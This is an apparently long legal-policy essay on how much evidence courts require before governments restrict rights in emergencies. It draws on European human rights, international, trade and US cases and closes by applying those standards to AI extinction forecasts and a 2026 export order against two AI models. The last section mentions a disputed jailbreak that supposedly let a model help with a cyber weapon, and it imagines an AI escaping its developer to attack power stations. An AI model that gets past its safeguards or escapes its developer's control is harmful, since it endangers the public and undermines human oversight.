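Governments have a reason to exaggerate danger because they gain power in emergencies, and they often hold evidence that nobody else can see. A high standard of proof makes it harder for them to restrict people on a pretext, but it also stops them from acting on some real dangers.

Suppose a government hears a thousand alarms, and ten are true. Under a lenient standard, it acts on all ten and on 200 false ones. Under a strict standard, it acts on six true alarms and ten false ones. The strict standard results in 190 fewer needless restrictions and four more disasters. If only the costs of error count, the strict standard is better as long as a disaster is less than 47.5 times as bad as a needless restriction. If violating rights makes each needless restriction ten times worse, that threshold rises to 475 times the harm of a restriction before rights are counted.

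A government that demands too much proof before acting against floods or epidemics can lower its standard after failing to act on a real threat. It can't do that after human extinction, so experience could only teach it that it had demanded too little proof. This is a reason to be wary of a standard that looks successful because nothing terrible has happened yet.

A strict standard is also poor protection against a government willing to invent evidence, because such a government can invent strong evidence as well as weak. Courts that can examine secret files, powers that expire, and penalties for officials who lie would do more to stop this abuse and would interfere less with responses to real threats.

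## What evidence does human rights law require in an emergency?

States that join a human rights treaty agree in advance on when they may suspend rights. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that a court in Strasbourg enforces, lets a state derogate from some of its obligations in time of war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The article specifies no probability or standard of proof, so judges have had to work out what a government must show.

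### The conditions of Article 15

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) lists the conditions for derogating from the Convention in an emergency. The emergency must be actual or imminent, affect the whole population and threaten the organised life of the community, although the crisis may occur in only one region, as in Northern Ireland. It must also be exceptional, meaning that the restrictions the Convention allows in ordinary times are plainly inadequate. A government has no grounds for derogating if, for example, the police could end a riot by closing two streets and arresting the stone-throwers.

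Even in a real emergency, the state may do only what the situation strictly requires and must not break its other obligations under international law. Judges ask whether ordinary laws would have been enough, whether there are safeguards against abuse and whether the government keeps reviewing the need for its measures. Judges become stricter as the emergency subsides, so a government cannot rely indefinitely on the evidence it started with.

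The state must also tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the organisation that drew up the Convention, what measures it has taken and why. The Secretary General passes this information to the other member states. A twelve-day delay in notifying the Secretary General was acceptable in one case, but three months was too long in another.

Some rights remain in force whatever the evidence. No emergency permits torture, slavery or punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they did them. The right to life also remains in force, except for deaths from lawful acts of war. A state may suspend free expression, privacy and liberty if it can prove that the emergency justifies doing so.

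In 1957 Ireland began detaining suspected members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) without trial. *The Administration of Justice During States of Emergency*, a training chapter for judges and lawyers, recounts the European Court of Human Rights' reasoning in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961). The Court accepted that ordinary law had kept Ireland's public institutions working more or less normally. But it held that the government had "reasonably deduced" an emergency from three facts: a secret army was operating on its territory, that army was also attacking targets across the border, and the violence had been increasing steadily since the autumn of 1956. The judges therefore asked whether the government could reasonably conclude that there was an emergency, which is easier to show than that the conclusion was correct.

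### The Belmarsh detainees

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated from the right to liberty. It wanted to detain foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport, because they might face torture in their own countries. It held sixteen people without charge, many of them in Belmarsh prison. Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked the United Kingdom, and in October 2001 the Home Secretary told Parliament that there was no immediate intelligence of a specific threat to the country.

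In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided by eight judges to one that there was nevertheless an emergency, though two of the eight had considerable hesitation. Lord Hope found ample evidence that al-Qaeda had the will and the means to kill on a huge scale. He didn't think an attack was imminent, but he thought the threat of one was already an emergency. He also noted that terrorists strike without warning, so it might never be possible to call an attack imminent.

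Lord Hoffmann dissented. He accepted that there was credible evidence of a threat of serious attacks, but he did not think they would endanger "our institutions of government or our existence as a civil community". In his view, laws like this one were a greater threat to the life of the nation than terrorism. He disagreed with his colleagues about how grave the danger was, so stronger evidence that an attack was coming would not have met his objection. A disaster that killed a tenth of the population would presumably pass his test, and the dispute would then be about how likely or imminent it was.

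The detainees still won, because the judges examined the measure much more closely than the danger. The law allowed the government to detain only foreigners, yet intelligence reports suggested that more than a thousand people from the United Kingdom had attended training camps in Afghanistan within five years. The law also let detainees leave for any country that would take them, and one went to Morocco and another to France. Lord Bingham found this hard to reconcile with a belief that they were dangerous. He also described the bail conditions of another detainee, who had to stay at home, wear an electronic tag and telephone a security company five times a day. If conditions like these would prevent terrorism, the government did not need to imprison people.

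A government's own conduct can count as evidence against it. If ministers say that a group of people threatens the life of the nation but allow them to move to France, a judge may doubt that the threat is so serious or that the government's response to it is appropriate.

The ruling brought neither release nor compensation, so eleven of the detainees complained to the European Court of Human Rights in January 2005. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the court agreed with the House of Lords that there had been an emergency and that the detentions were disproportionate. It held that the authorities could reasonably fear an attack without warning at any time, and that the imminence requirement did not oblige a state to "wait for disaster to strike". This stretches "imminent" to cover a danger that could materialise at any moment, even if nobody can say it will happen soon.

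The Court also held that judges should assess an emergency mainly by the facts known when the state derogated. This protects a government whose reasonable fears never come true. But judges may take later events into account, and the Court noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown the danger to be real.

The Court called it striking that the United Kingdom was the only Convention state to derogate because of al-Qaeda, although others also faced threats. This resembles disagreement between equals, since other governments had looked at a similar danger and not declared an emergency. They may, however, have thought that their ordinary powers were enough. The Court accepted that each government could make its own assessment, so disagreement among states did not rule out the United Kingdom's claim that it faced an emergency.

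The European Court of Human Rights deferred less to the government's reasons for detaining only foreigners. The government argued that detaining British Muslims as well might help extremists to recruit. It produced no evidence that British Muslims would react worse if it detained citizens than if it detained foreign Muslims, and the Court rejected the argument. The Court found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to liberty of nine of the eleven applicants.

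Even when a state has proved that there is a general emergency, it still needs evidence against each person it detains. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the attempted coup of 2016 had created an emergency in Turkey. It still ruled against Turkey in several cases because the authorities had detained people without any facts to support their suspicions.

### Two governments that failed to prove an emergency

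On 21 April 1967 army officers seized power in Greece and suspended constitutional rights, citing internal dangers to public order and state security. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands took the new government to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before they could reach the Court. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Recommendation 574 (1969)* described the proceedings as a chance for the government to "demonstrate the necessity for the measures taken".

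The Greek officers said they had forestalled a Communist takeover. The European Commission of Human Rights concluded in 1969 that the evidence did not show that a takeover was imminent, and that no emergency justified the derogation. The government had also failed to send the Council of Europe copies of all its emergency measures. In the cases about Northern Ireland and south-eastern Turkey, nobody disputed that there was an emergency. Greece's opponents disputed it in detail, so the Commission had to test the government's account against theirs.

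The Armenian government lost a similar argument in 2021. After a disputed presidential election in February 2008, opposition supporters protested in Yerevan for more than a week. Early on 1 March the police cleared their camp by force. Ten people died in the clashes that followed, and that night the president declared a state of emergency for 20 days. News media could report on national affairs only by repeating official information. The disorder ended within hours, but over the next two weeks security officers twice stopped an opposition newspaper from going to print.

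The newspaper's publisher went to the Administrative Court, which said that only the Constitutional Court could hear the case. The Constitutional Court then said that a company had no right to bring it. Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog on the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, called the publisher's position a legal vacuum.

In *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the situation had been very tense but found that the government had not shown a threat to the life of the nation. The government had relied on its own description of events and on a parliamentary inquiry that called the emergency decree necessary. It had claimed that the protesters had firearms and attacked first. The Court found no evidence that the protesters who used violence had anything but improvised weapons, or that they had caused any of the deaths. Most of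 the crowd seems to have stayed peaceful while small groups fought the police in nearby streets. The Court also noted that no Armenian court had ever examined whether the emergency was necessary.

The Court found no emergency in Yerevan, where ten people had died, but accepted one in the Belmarsh case, even though al-Qaeda had killed nobody on British soil when the United Kingdom derogated. In the British case, a special tribunal had heard witnesses under cross-examination and read the secret intelligence, and two higher courts had then reviewed its findings. The Armenian government was asking the Court to trust an account that no independent body had tested and that credible reports contradicted.

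Another possible explanation is that both governments lost because they were silencing their political opponents, which judges have good reason to distrust. The two cases may therefore show less about how strong the evidence must be than about how judges treat a government that appears to be protecting itself. Neither shows how the Court would treat a government that relied in good faith on a disputed forecast.

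### The Covenant and the Siracusa Principles

The worldwide counterpart of Article 15 is Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It too lets a state suspend rights only when the life of the nation is threatened, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state must also officially proclaim the emergency, and its measures may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Its list of rights that a state can never suspend is longer than the European one and includes freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

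The Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, has put the burden of proof on governments. In *Landinelli Silva v. Uruguay*, it held that a state must support any claim of exceptional circumstances with a detailed account of the facts. Without one, the Committee cannot conclude that the state had valid reasons to depart from the normal rules.

The Siracusa Principles, the United Nations guide to the Covenant's limitation and derogation clauses, are worded even more strictly, but they are not binding like a treaty. Principle 62 requires a government to proclaim an emergency in good faith and based on an objective assessment. The state bears the burden of proof for both limitations (principle 12) and derogations (principle 64). Principle 54 requires each emergency measure to address an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and bars states from imposing one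 "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger".

Principle 54 cannot rule out all prevention, because any danger that has not yet caused harm is in some sense potential. The word "merely" suggests that it excludes fear based on too little evidence. Suppose engineers find a widening crack in a dam and calculate that the dam may burst within days. The government can point to an imminent danger when it orders people out of the valley. If the engineers know only that a few dams of the same design have failed over the past century, an order to leave would be based on little more than apprehension.

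The threat from al-Qaeda in 2001 fell between these two cases. The group had shown it could carry out attacks and wanted to carry out more, but nobody knew of a particular plot against the United Kingdom. The detainees argued in Strasbourg that no court had ever accepted an "inchoate fear" of attack as an emergency. A judge who applied principle 54 strictly might have agreed with them.

### Strict wording and lenient review

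The texts require an imminent threat to a whole nation, but the European Court usually accepts a government's word that there is one. It gives governments a "wide margin of appreciation", meaning room to make their own judgement, because they are in direct and continuous contact with events and so are better placed than an international judge to assess them. Judges in Strasbourg also learn about an emergency years later, when it is easier to stay calm.

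Wallace (2020), in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, criticises the Court for "extreme deference". He calculates that the average derogation has lasted 1,437 days, about four years, and that the United Kingdom's first derogation for Northern Ireland lasted more than 30 years. The Court has never required an emergency to be temporary. Wallace also lists British colonies, including Kenya and Cyprus, where the government had derogated and its agents used brutal interrogation methods. Such abuses are a reason to examine claims of emergency more carefully, because a mistaken claim may badly harm people.

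The case for deferring to a government is strongest when it has information that judges lack, such as reports from informants inside a terrorist group. The case is weaker when the government relies on a forecast based on published research, because it may understand the evidence no better than other readers do. Under Principle 57 of the Siracusa Principles, national authorities' judgment about whether a measure is strictly required is also not conclusive.

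National judges have less reason to defer to a government than the European Court of Human Rights does, so a government that derogates may face stricter review in its own courts. In the Belmarsh case, the government argued that the House of Lords should have allowed it the same wide margin that the European Court allows. The European Court replied that the margin concerns relations between an international court and a state, and cannot apply in the same way between a government and its own courts. It added that proportionality is ultimately for judges to decide.

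In practice, a government may need only credible evidence and a reasonable inference to establish the danger, provided that someone independent has tested them. To justify suspending rights in response, it must also show a real connection between the danger and the people whose rights it suspends, and explain why a milder measure would not work.

### Why states usually start with ordinary limitations

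A state that wants to restrict rights rarely has to declare an emergency. Most of the rights it is likely to restrict, including free expression, privacy and freedom of assembly, have clauses that allow limits in ordinary times. When someone challenges a measure taken during an emergency, the European Court of Human Rights first asks whether those clauses justify it, and considers the state's derogation only if they don't.

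The table compares what the United Nations guide requires for each.

| | Ordinary limitation | Derogation |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A pressing public or social need | An actual or imminent threat to the life of the nation |
| Measure | Proportionate, and no more restrictive than its purpose requires | Strictly necessary, where ordinary limitations would be inadequate |
| Formalities | A clear and accessible law already in force | An official proclamation and immediate notice to other states |
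| Assessment | Based on objective considerations | Objective and in good faith |
| Burden of proof | On the state | On the state |

A limitation on rights does not require an imminent danger. A government can require buildings to withstand an earthquake that may not come for a century, because builders have to act long before it comes. The government still needs objective reasons to think that the danger is real and that the need to act is pressing now. It must also choose a legal purpose that fits the danger. Under the Siracusa Principles, national security covers only force or the threat of force against the nation, so a government worried about a deadly accident would have to rely on public safety instead.

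A state cannot easily avoid the rules on emergencies by defending a measure as an ordinary limitation on a right. After rejecting Armenia's derogation, the European Court of Human Rights judged the newspaper ban as an ordinary limitation on free expression. It was prepared to accept that the ban was meant to prevent disorder, but it still found a violation. A state may not keep a publication from the public, even on national security grounds, unless the publication contains hate speech or incites violence. That rule comes from cases about political views, and a technical paper that explained how to make a weapon would raise a different problem.

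The right to liberty is the main exception. The Convention lists all the grounds on which a state may detain someone, and preventing a suspected future danger is not generally one of them. The United Kingdom asked the Court to balance the detainees' liberty against the public's safety, and the Court refused. A state that wants to detain people without charge because they might do harm will therefore usually have to derogate. Inspecting their computers or restricting what they publish interferes with rights that the state can limit without derogating.

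The covid-19 pandemic showed how far governments can restrict rights without derogating. Wallace considers it a textbook case for derogation, but only ten states derogated from the Convention. Many others imposed very similar restrictions on movement and gatherings without doing so. The Human Rights Committee had advised in 2001 that the limits ordinarily allowed on movement and assembly would generally be enough in a natural disaster or a major industrial accident.

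Wallace thinks this preference has a drawback, because a derogation marks a measure as exceptional, whereas a restriction passed as ordinary law can remain long after the danger has gone. He suspects that some governments did not need to derogate for covid-19 because earlier emergencies had left them with wide enough ordinary powers. He proposes amending Article 15 to require that emergency measures have an expiry date and that states review them regularly.

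## How have courts treated dangers on which scientists disagreed?

Judges have less reason to defer to a government about the dangers of a dam, a food additive or a disease than about secret intelligence, because both sides can hire scientists to study those dangers. But judges can rarely tell which scientists are right, so the outcome may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

### The dams on the Danube

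In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build two linked dams on the Danube. The upper dam, at Gabčíkovo, would hold water back and release it through turbines twice a day, when demand for electricity was highest. The lower dam, about 120 kilometres downstream at Nagymaros, would smooth out the resulting surges.

By spring 1989 the Gabčíkovo dam was 85% complete, but builders had done little more than preparatory work at Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in May to study the environmental risks, and abandoned the dam in October. After years of failed talks, Czechoslovakia went ahead alone in 1992 and diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own territory. The dispute went to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main judicial body, which hears disputes between states. Slovakia took Czechoslovakia's place in the case, *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros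 Project* (1997).

Hungary accepted that the treaty was in force in 1989 but pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". In international law, this plea is the closest equivalent to overriding a right, here Czechoslovakia's right to the dams. Even a successful plea would only have excused the breach, and Hungary conceded that it would still owe compensation.

A plea of necessity has five conditions. The state must be protecting an essential interest, a "grave and imminent peril" must threaten that interest, and breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect it. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and the state pleading necessity must not have contributed to the situation.

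Hungary predicted that groundwater would fall across a large wetland, that a stagnant reservoir would foul the water beneath it, and that many plants and animals would die out. It also predicted that the river would scour its bed below Nagymaros and damage the riverbank wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Slovakia called these predictions far too pessimistic. It said that engineers could fix most of the problems, and that Hungary was assuming an extreme way of running the turbines that the two governments had never agreed to.

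Both sides filed a great deal of scientific evidence, and the judges spent four days inspecting the river. They declined to say whose science was better, because they thought Hungary's plea failed either way.

The court explained in paragraph 54 of its judgment that Hungary's uncertainties, however serious, could not "alone, establish the objective existence of a 'peril'". A peril is a risk rather than actual damage, but a state must have established that the peril exists by the time it acts, and fear of a possible peril is not enough.

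Under the International Court's standard, a peril far in the future can count as imminent if its arrival is already "certain and inevitable". If a chemical spill were seeping through rock towards a city's wells and would definitely reach them in thirty years, the state would not have to wait until the danger was close before acting. Learned Hand's rule on dangerous speech let the gravity of an evil make up for its improbability, but the International Court made no exception to its requirement of certainty, even for grave dangers.

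Hungary's evidence fell far short of this standard. Its Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of measurements after the Gabčíkovo works were finished. The Court took the report as a sign that nobody had established a peril. That seems harsh, since Hungary could apparently have obtained the proof only after the works it feared were finished.

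The Court also found that Hungary had milder options. It could have added gravel to the river below Nagymaros to replace what the current washed away, or treated river water to supply Budapest with drinking water. Treatment would have cost more, but the Court did not accept extra cost as a reason to break the treaty. It added that Hungary had helped create its own predicament, having asked for faster construction only three months before it stopped work. The Court held that Czechoslovakia had also acted unlawfully when it diverted the river.

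Nagy (2022), one of Hungary's former lawyers in the case, suggests in *Buds to Blossom Later* that the Court might have decided differently if states had by then accepted the precautionary principle. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious harm. Later events have not shown who was right. Nobody built the Nagymaros dam, so most of the harms Hungary feared from it could not occur, and the river became cleaner as the region's heavy industry collapsed. But a 2017 study that Nagy quotes found that rare floodplain forests near Gabčíkovo had slowly deteriorated over 23 years.

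### Can a state ever prove the peril?

In 2001 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, completed a set of articles on states' responsibility for breaking them. Article 25 sets out the plea of necessity in much the same terms as the Danube case. In its commentary on the article, the commission (2007) accepts that informed experts will often disagree about dangers to the environment or the safety of large structures, and that such disagreement does not automatically defeat the plea. A state may act despite some uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

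This could mean that a state has to prove only the risk, as with the revolver that has one bullet in six chambers. A well-evidenced 10% chance of disaster might then be enough, while a disputed one would not. But the commentary gives no figure, and for distant dangers it repeats the words "certain and inevitable", which do not describe a 10% chance.

The commentary's clearest example of a state acting in an emergency without objection involved hardly any forecasting. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and began to leak oil. When other remedies failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no other state protested. Russia had to forecast further ahead in 1893, when it banned seal hunting in part of the high seas just before the season opened. It called the ban precautionary and offered to negotiate a lasting agreement with Britain.

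Paddeu and Waibel (2021), in *Necessity 20 Years On*, argue that the standard of proof for a plea of necessity is infeasible in many situations of risk and uncertainty. In their view, a state can almost never prove that it chose the "only way" to avert a peril, and it is unrealistic to ask for such proof in a pandemic or a financial crisis. They also accuse tribunals of judging governments with hindsight. They note that states have begun to write their own exceptions into investment treaties because the general plea has been of so little use to them.

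The rule may also have a weaker legal basis than it seems. The Court called necessity part of customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding, but it cited only the Commission's draft as authority, and the Commission then cited the Court. Sloane (2012) criticises this circular citation in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, though he does not want to make the plea easier. Courts and legislatures can check claims of necessity within a country, and he doubts that the international system has reliable equivalents.

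Since the Danube case, international law has placed more obligations on those who want to build. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the Court held that a state must assess a project's environmental impact in advance if the project might seriously harm a neighbouring state. But it declined to hold that precaution reverses the burden of proof.

### Acting on a minority opinion

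Trade law sets a lower standard for governments that want to act early. In the 1980s the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules require food safety measures to be "based on" a risk assessment.

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled in 1998, in *EC–Hormones*, that a risk assessment need not reach a single conclusion or follow the majority of scientists. Governments usually act on mainstream science, but a responsible government may also act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". Its case for doing so is stronger when the risk is to life and seems imminent. The trade rules set no minimum size of risk, but the theoretical doubt that science can never remove does not count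 as a risk.

The European Communities lost even under this lenient test. Most of their studies had found the hormones safe if farmers used them properly. Other studies showed that such hormones could cause cancer, but had not examined the residues left in meat. There was almost no evidence about one of the six hormones.

They also had the opinion of one scientist, George Lucier, who advised the WTO panel that first heard the case. He said that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from oestrogen used to fatten cattle. The Appellate Body calculated that this could mean up to 371 cases in the European Union, although it applied a figure for women to the whole population. It held that Lucier's opinion alone could not outweigh the studies that had examined residues in meat, because he had not based his figure on such research. It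 did not dismiss the estimate as too small.

The European Communities also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones. The Appellate Body agreed that a risk assessment may cover misuse and weak enforcement, because people also face risks outside the laboratory. But nobody had properly assessed how often misuse happened or what effects it had.

European courts faced a similar dispute over virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, and that related human medicines would then stop working. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. EU ministers banned the additive anyway in 1998, and its manufacturer, Pfizer, sued.

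In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. According to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, the judges did not require conclusive evidence about whether the risk was real or how serious the harm would be. But they held that a government may not rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", and must first assess how probable and how serious the harm is. The ministers could depart from their committee's conclusion if they gave reasons of at least equal scientific quality. The ministers had relied on parts of the committee's own analysis, a Danish experiment with rats and reports from other health bodies. UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, records that the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims.

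The European courts are less willing to force a government to act. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (2020) examines cases in which people complained that EU rules protected them too little. It argues that the judges have applied a quantitative threshold of risk to such complaints, and that this approach is lawful but not fully consistent with the idea of precaution.

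### When American doctors and psychologists disagreed

In 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the board of health ordered residents to be vaccinated. Henning Jacobson refused and was fined five dollars. He offered to prove that vaccination was dangerous and did not work, but the trial judge would not hear the evidence. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by seven votes to two. It knew that some doctors rejected vaccination, but held that the legislature, not a jury, should choose between medical theories. The Court said judges should step in only if a health law had no real or substantial connection to public health, or plainly invaded constitutional rights.

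A century later the Supreme Court twice considered bans on a method of late abortion. Some doctors thought the method was occasionally the safest for the woman, while others denied that it was ever necessary. In *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000), the Court struck down Nebraska's ban by five votes to four, partly because it had no exception for the woman's health. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that divided medical opinion "signals the presence of risk, not its absence".

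In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Court upheld a similar federal ban, again by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that legislatures have wide discretion when medicine is uncertain. He also pointed out that some of Congress's findings were false, including a claim that no medical school taught the method. But he thought safe alternatives remained, and that a woman with a particular medical need could bring her own case. The federal law also defined the banned method more precisely than the law struck down in 2000, and Justice Samuel Alito had replaced Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who had voted with the majority in that earlier case. The Court no longer recognises a constitutional right to abortion.

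The state fared worse when it tried to restrict speech. California had banned the sale of violent video games to children, citing psychologists who linked the games to aggression. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the state asked the Supreme Court to let legislators choose between competing studies. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that California bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

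Most of the studies showed a correlation, but Scalia thought that none proved that the games caused aggression. The effects were small, and one of the state's experts had found similar effects from cartoons, which California had not restricted. The industry's age-rating system already did much of what the law was meant to do. Breyer, in dissent, thought that the studies were good enough for the Court to defer to the legislature, since judges lacked the expertise to settle the matter.

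### The right at stake and the burden of proof

The table shows who stood to lose in each of these cases if the science stayed unclear.

| Case | What the measure restricted | Who bore the doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube dams (1997) | A neighbour's treaty rights | The state that stopped work | Breach not excused |
| *EC–Hormones* (1998) | Trade in treated meat | The complaining states, then the European Communities | Ban broke the rules |
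| *Pfizer* (2002) | Sales of one antibiotic | Mostly the manufacturer | Ban upheld |
| *Jacobson* (1905) | Freedom to refuse a vaccine | The man who refused | Fine upheld |
| *Stenberg* (2000) | Abortion | The state | Ban struck down |
| *Gonzales* (2007) | Abortion | The doctors who sued | Ban upheld |
| *Brown* (2011) | Free speech | The state | Ban struck down |

The side that had to overcome the scientific doubt nearly always lost. The hormones case is the partial exception, because the United States and Canada had to make an initial case and did. *Stenberg* and *Gonzales* show the pattern most clearly, because the right and the medical dispute were almost the same in both. But judges may sometimes place the burden on the side they already think should lose, so the burden may not explain the result.

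The importance of the right helps decide where the burden of proof falls. California needed stronger proof to limit the sale of violent games to children than Massachusetts needed to compel an injection, although the injection seems a greater intrusion. One reason is that American courts give speech special protection, even speech that many people consider worthless. Another is that they had not yet developed their strictest tests in 1905, when the Massachusetts case was decided.

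Everyone in *Jacobson* knew that smallpox was deadly and already in the city, and the dispute was about the remedy. In *Gonzales*, doctors disagreed about whether the ban would endanger women. So neither case shows that American judges would defer to a government when experts disagree about whether a danger exists. In *Brown*, experts did disagree about that, and the state lost.

Courts also consider how severe a measure is and whether a milder one was available. Pfizer lost the use of one product as a feed additive, whereas Hungary abandoned half of a joint project on which its neighbour had already spent heavily. The availability of gravel and water treatment as alternatives counted against Hungary, much as the age ratings counted against California. When such an alternative exists, a court may not have to decide how large the danger is.

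### When one body has weighed the evidence

Judges find scientific disputes easier when a body that both sides respect has already assessed the evidence. *The Challenge of Scientific Uncertainty in Future Investment Disputes* discusses one example, *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), alongside the Danube case. The tobacco company challenged Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets, including a requirement that health warnings cover 80% of the front and back. The arbitrators did not require Uruguay to carry out its own studies, because it could rely on the work behind the World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control.

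The clearest examples concern climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed the published research since 1988. Hundreds of scientists write each report. Governments approve the main summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings in court.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about global warming, which exposes them to dangerous heat. The European Court of Human Rights relied heavily on the IPCC's reports, whose findings Switzerland had not contested. It held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, because the country had missed an earlier target for cutting emissions and had not worked out how much more it could emit. The association had to show only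 that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that better Swiss policy would have prevented it.

The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in July 2025, in a unanimous advisory opinion on states' duties regarding the climate. In a 1997 case about the Danube, it had declined to choose between two conflicting sets of evidence. In 2025 the governments before it largely agreed on the science, and the court treated the IPCC's reports as the best available. It held that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a lack of full certainty does not justify putting off measures against serious or irreversible damage.

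These rulings concern governments that did too little, so they do not show how much proof a government needs before it restricts someone's rights. *KlimaSeniorinnen* left Switzerland considerable freedom to choose its methods, and anyone whose rights those methods restricted could still challenge the restriction as disproportionate. The harm was also easier to prove than a forecast, because heatwaves were already killing people.

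Courts do not always follow the opinion of a respected scientific body. The EU's ministers won against Pfizer although their own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. After *EC–Hormones*, the EU commissioned new research and kept its ban. When the dispute returned in 2008, the Appellate Body faulted a panel for taking advice from two scientists who had worked on the international assessments that the EU was contesting, and who therefore may not have been neutral.

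An agreed assessment also doesn't have to give a single number. In 2021 the IPCC concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run. If one party's expert told a court 2.5°C and the other's said 4°C, the judges would have to pick one or, as the International Court did in the Danube case, avoid the question. When a trusted body has examined the research and reported the whole range, judges can treat the range as an established fact and ask whether the measure is justified throughout it.

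## Can the present estimates of AI risk meet these standards?

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from a figure of 10%, which it attributes to many experts. That is more than three times the 3% given by the tournament's median AI expert. The table applies the main standards of proof to the 0.38% and 10% figures, and its first three rows assume that the restriction would certainly prevent extinction.

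| Standard | What the state must show | 0.38% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of error, if failing to act is 10 times as bad as restricting needlessly | A risk above 9.1% | Fails | Passes |
| The same, if it is 100 times as bad | A risk above 1.0% | Fails | Passes |
| The same, if it is 1,000 times as bad | A risk above 0.1% | Passes | Passes |
| Rights, judged by expected deaths | At least a million expected deaths | Passes (30 million) | Passes (800 million) |
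| Rights, judged by probability | Extinction more likely than not | Fails | Fails |
| Emergency derogation | An actual or imminent threat to the life of the nation | Fails | Fails |
| Necessity between states | An established peril, certain to arrive if it is distant | Fails | Fails |
| Precautionary regulation | A risk assessment that draws on respected scientific opinion | Depends on the assessment | Depends on the assessment |

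The forecasters' disagreement changes the outcome in only two rows. It matters only when failing to act is between 9 and about 260 times as bad as restricting needlessly. If the restriction has only a one in ten chance of working, the range is 99 to about 2,600. The disagreement doesn't affect the decision of someone who thinks extinction is a million times worse than a needless ban, or of a judge hearing a plea of necessity.

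Even a 10% risk is not enough for a derogation, because a danger spread over the rest of the century isn't imminent. If the risk is the same every year, it comes to about 0.14% a year. The judges in the Belmarsh case accepted that there was an emergency without a known plot, but al-Qaeda had already shown that it could kill on a large scale and wanted to. A government could make a similar argument about an AI system that had escaped its developer and was attacking power stations. The government's evidence would be about that system, and the forecast for 2100 would add little.

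The trade rules in the hormones case set no minimum size of risk for precautionary regulation, but they require an estimate to be backed by specific research. Either AI forecast could fail that requirement if a government simply quoted it. The government would have to explain which systems might cause the harm, by what steps, and what evidence supports each step.

### Blocking a model's release

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), the United States had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

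The order restricted Anthropic's freedom to trade, its customers' access to information and its foreign employees' freedom to do their jobs. It may also have restricted speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, count as speech. He still wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. If American courts treat weights as speech, they may apply the rule from the violent games case that ambiguous proof is not enough.

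The two sides argued about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Neither relied on an estimate of extinction. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were also present in other companies' public models.

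Engineers could have checked much of the government's claim by trying the same prompts on Fable and its rivals, so it was much easier to test than a forecast of extinction. Yet the government imposed the order without an independent test. The order did not go through a review by other agencies, and the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that it didn't have to (S&P Global, 2026).

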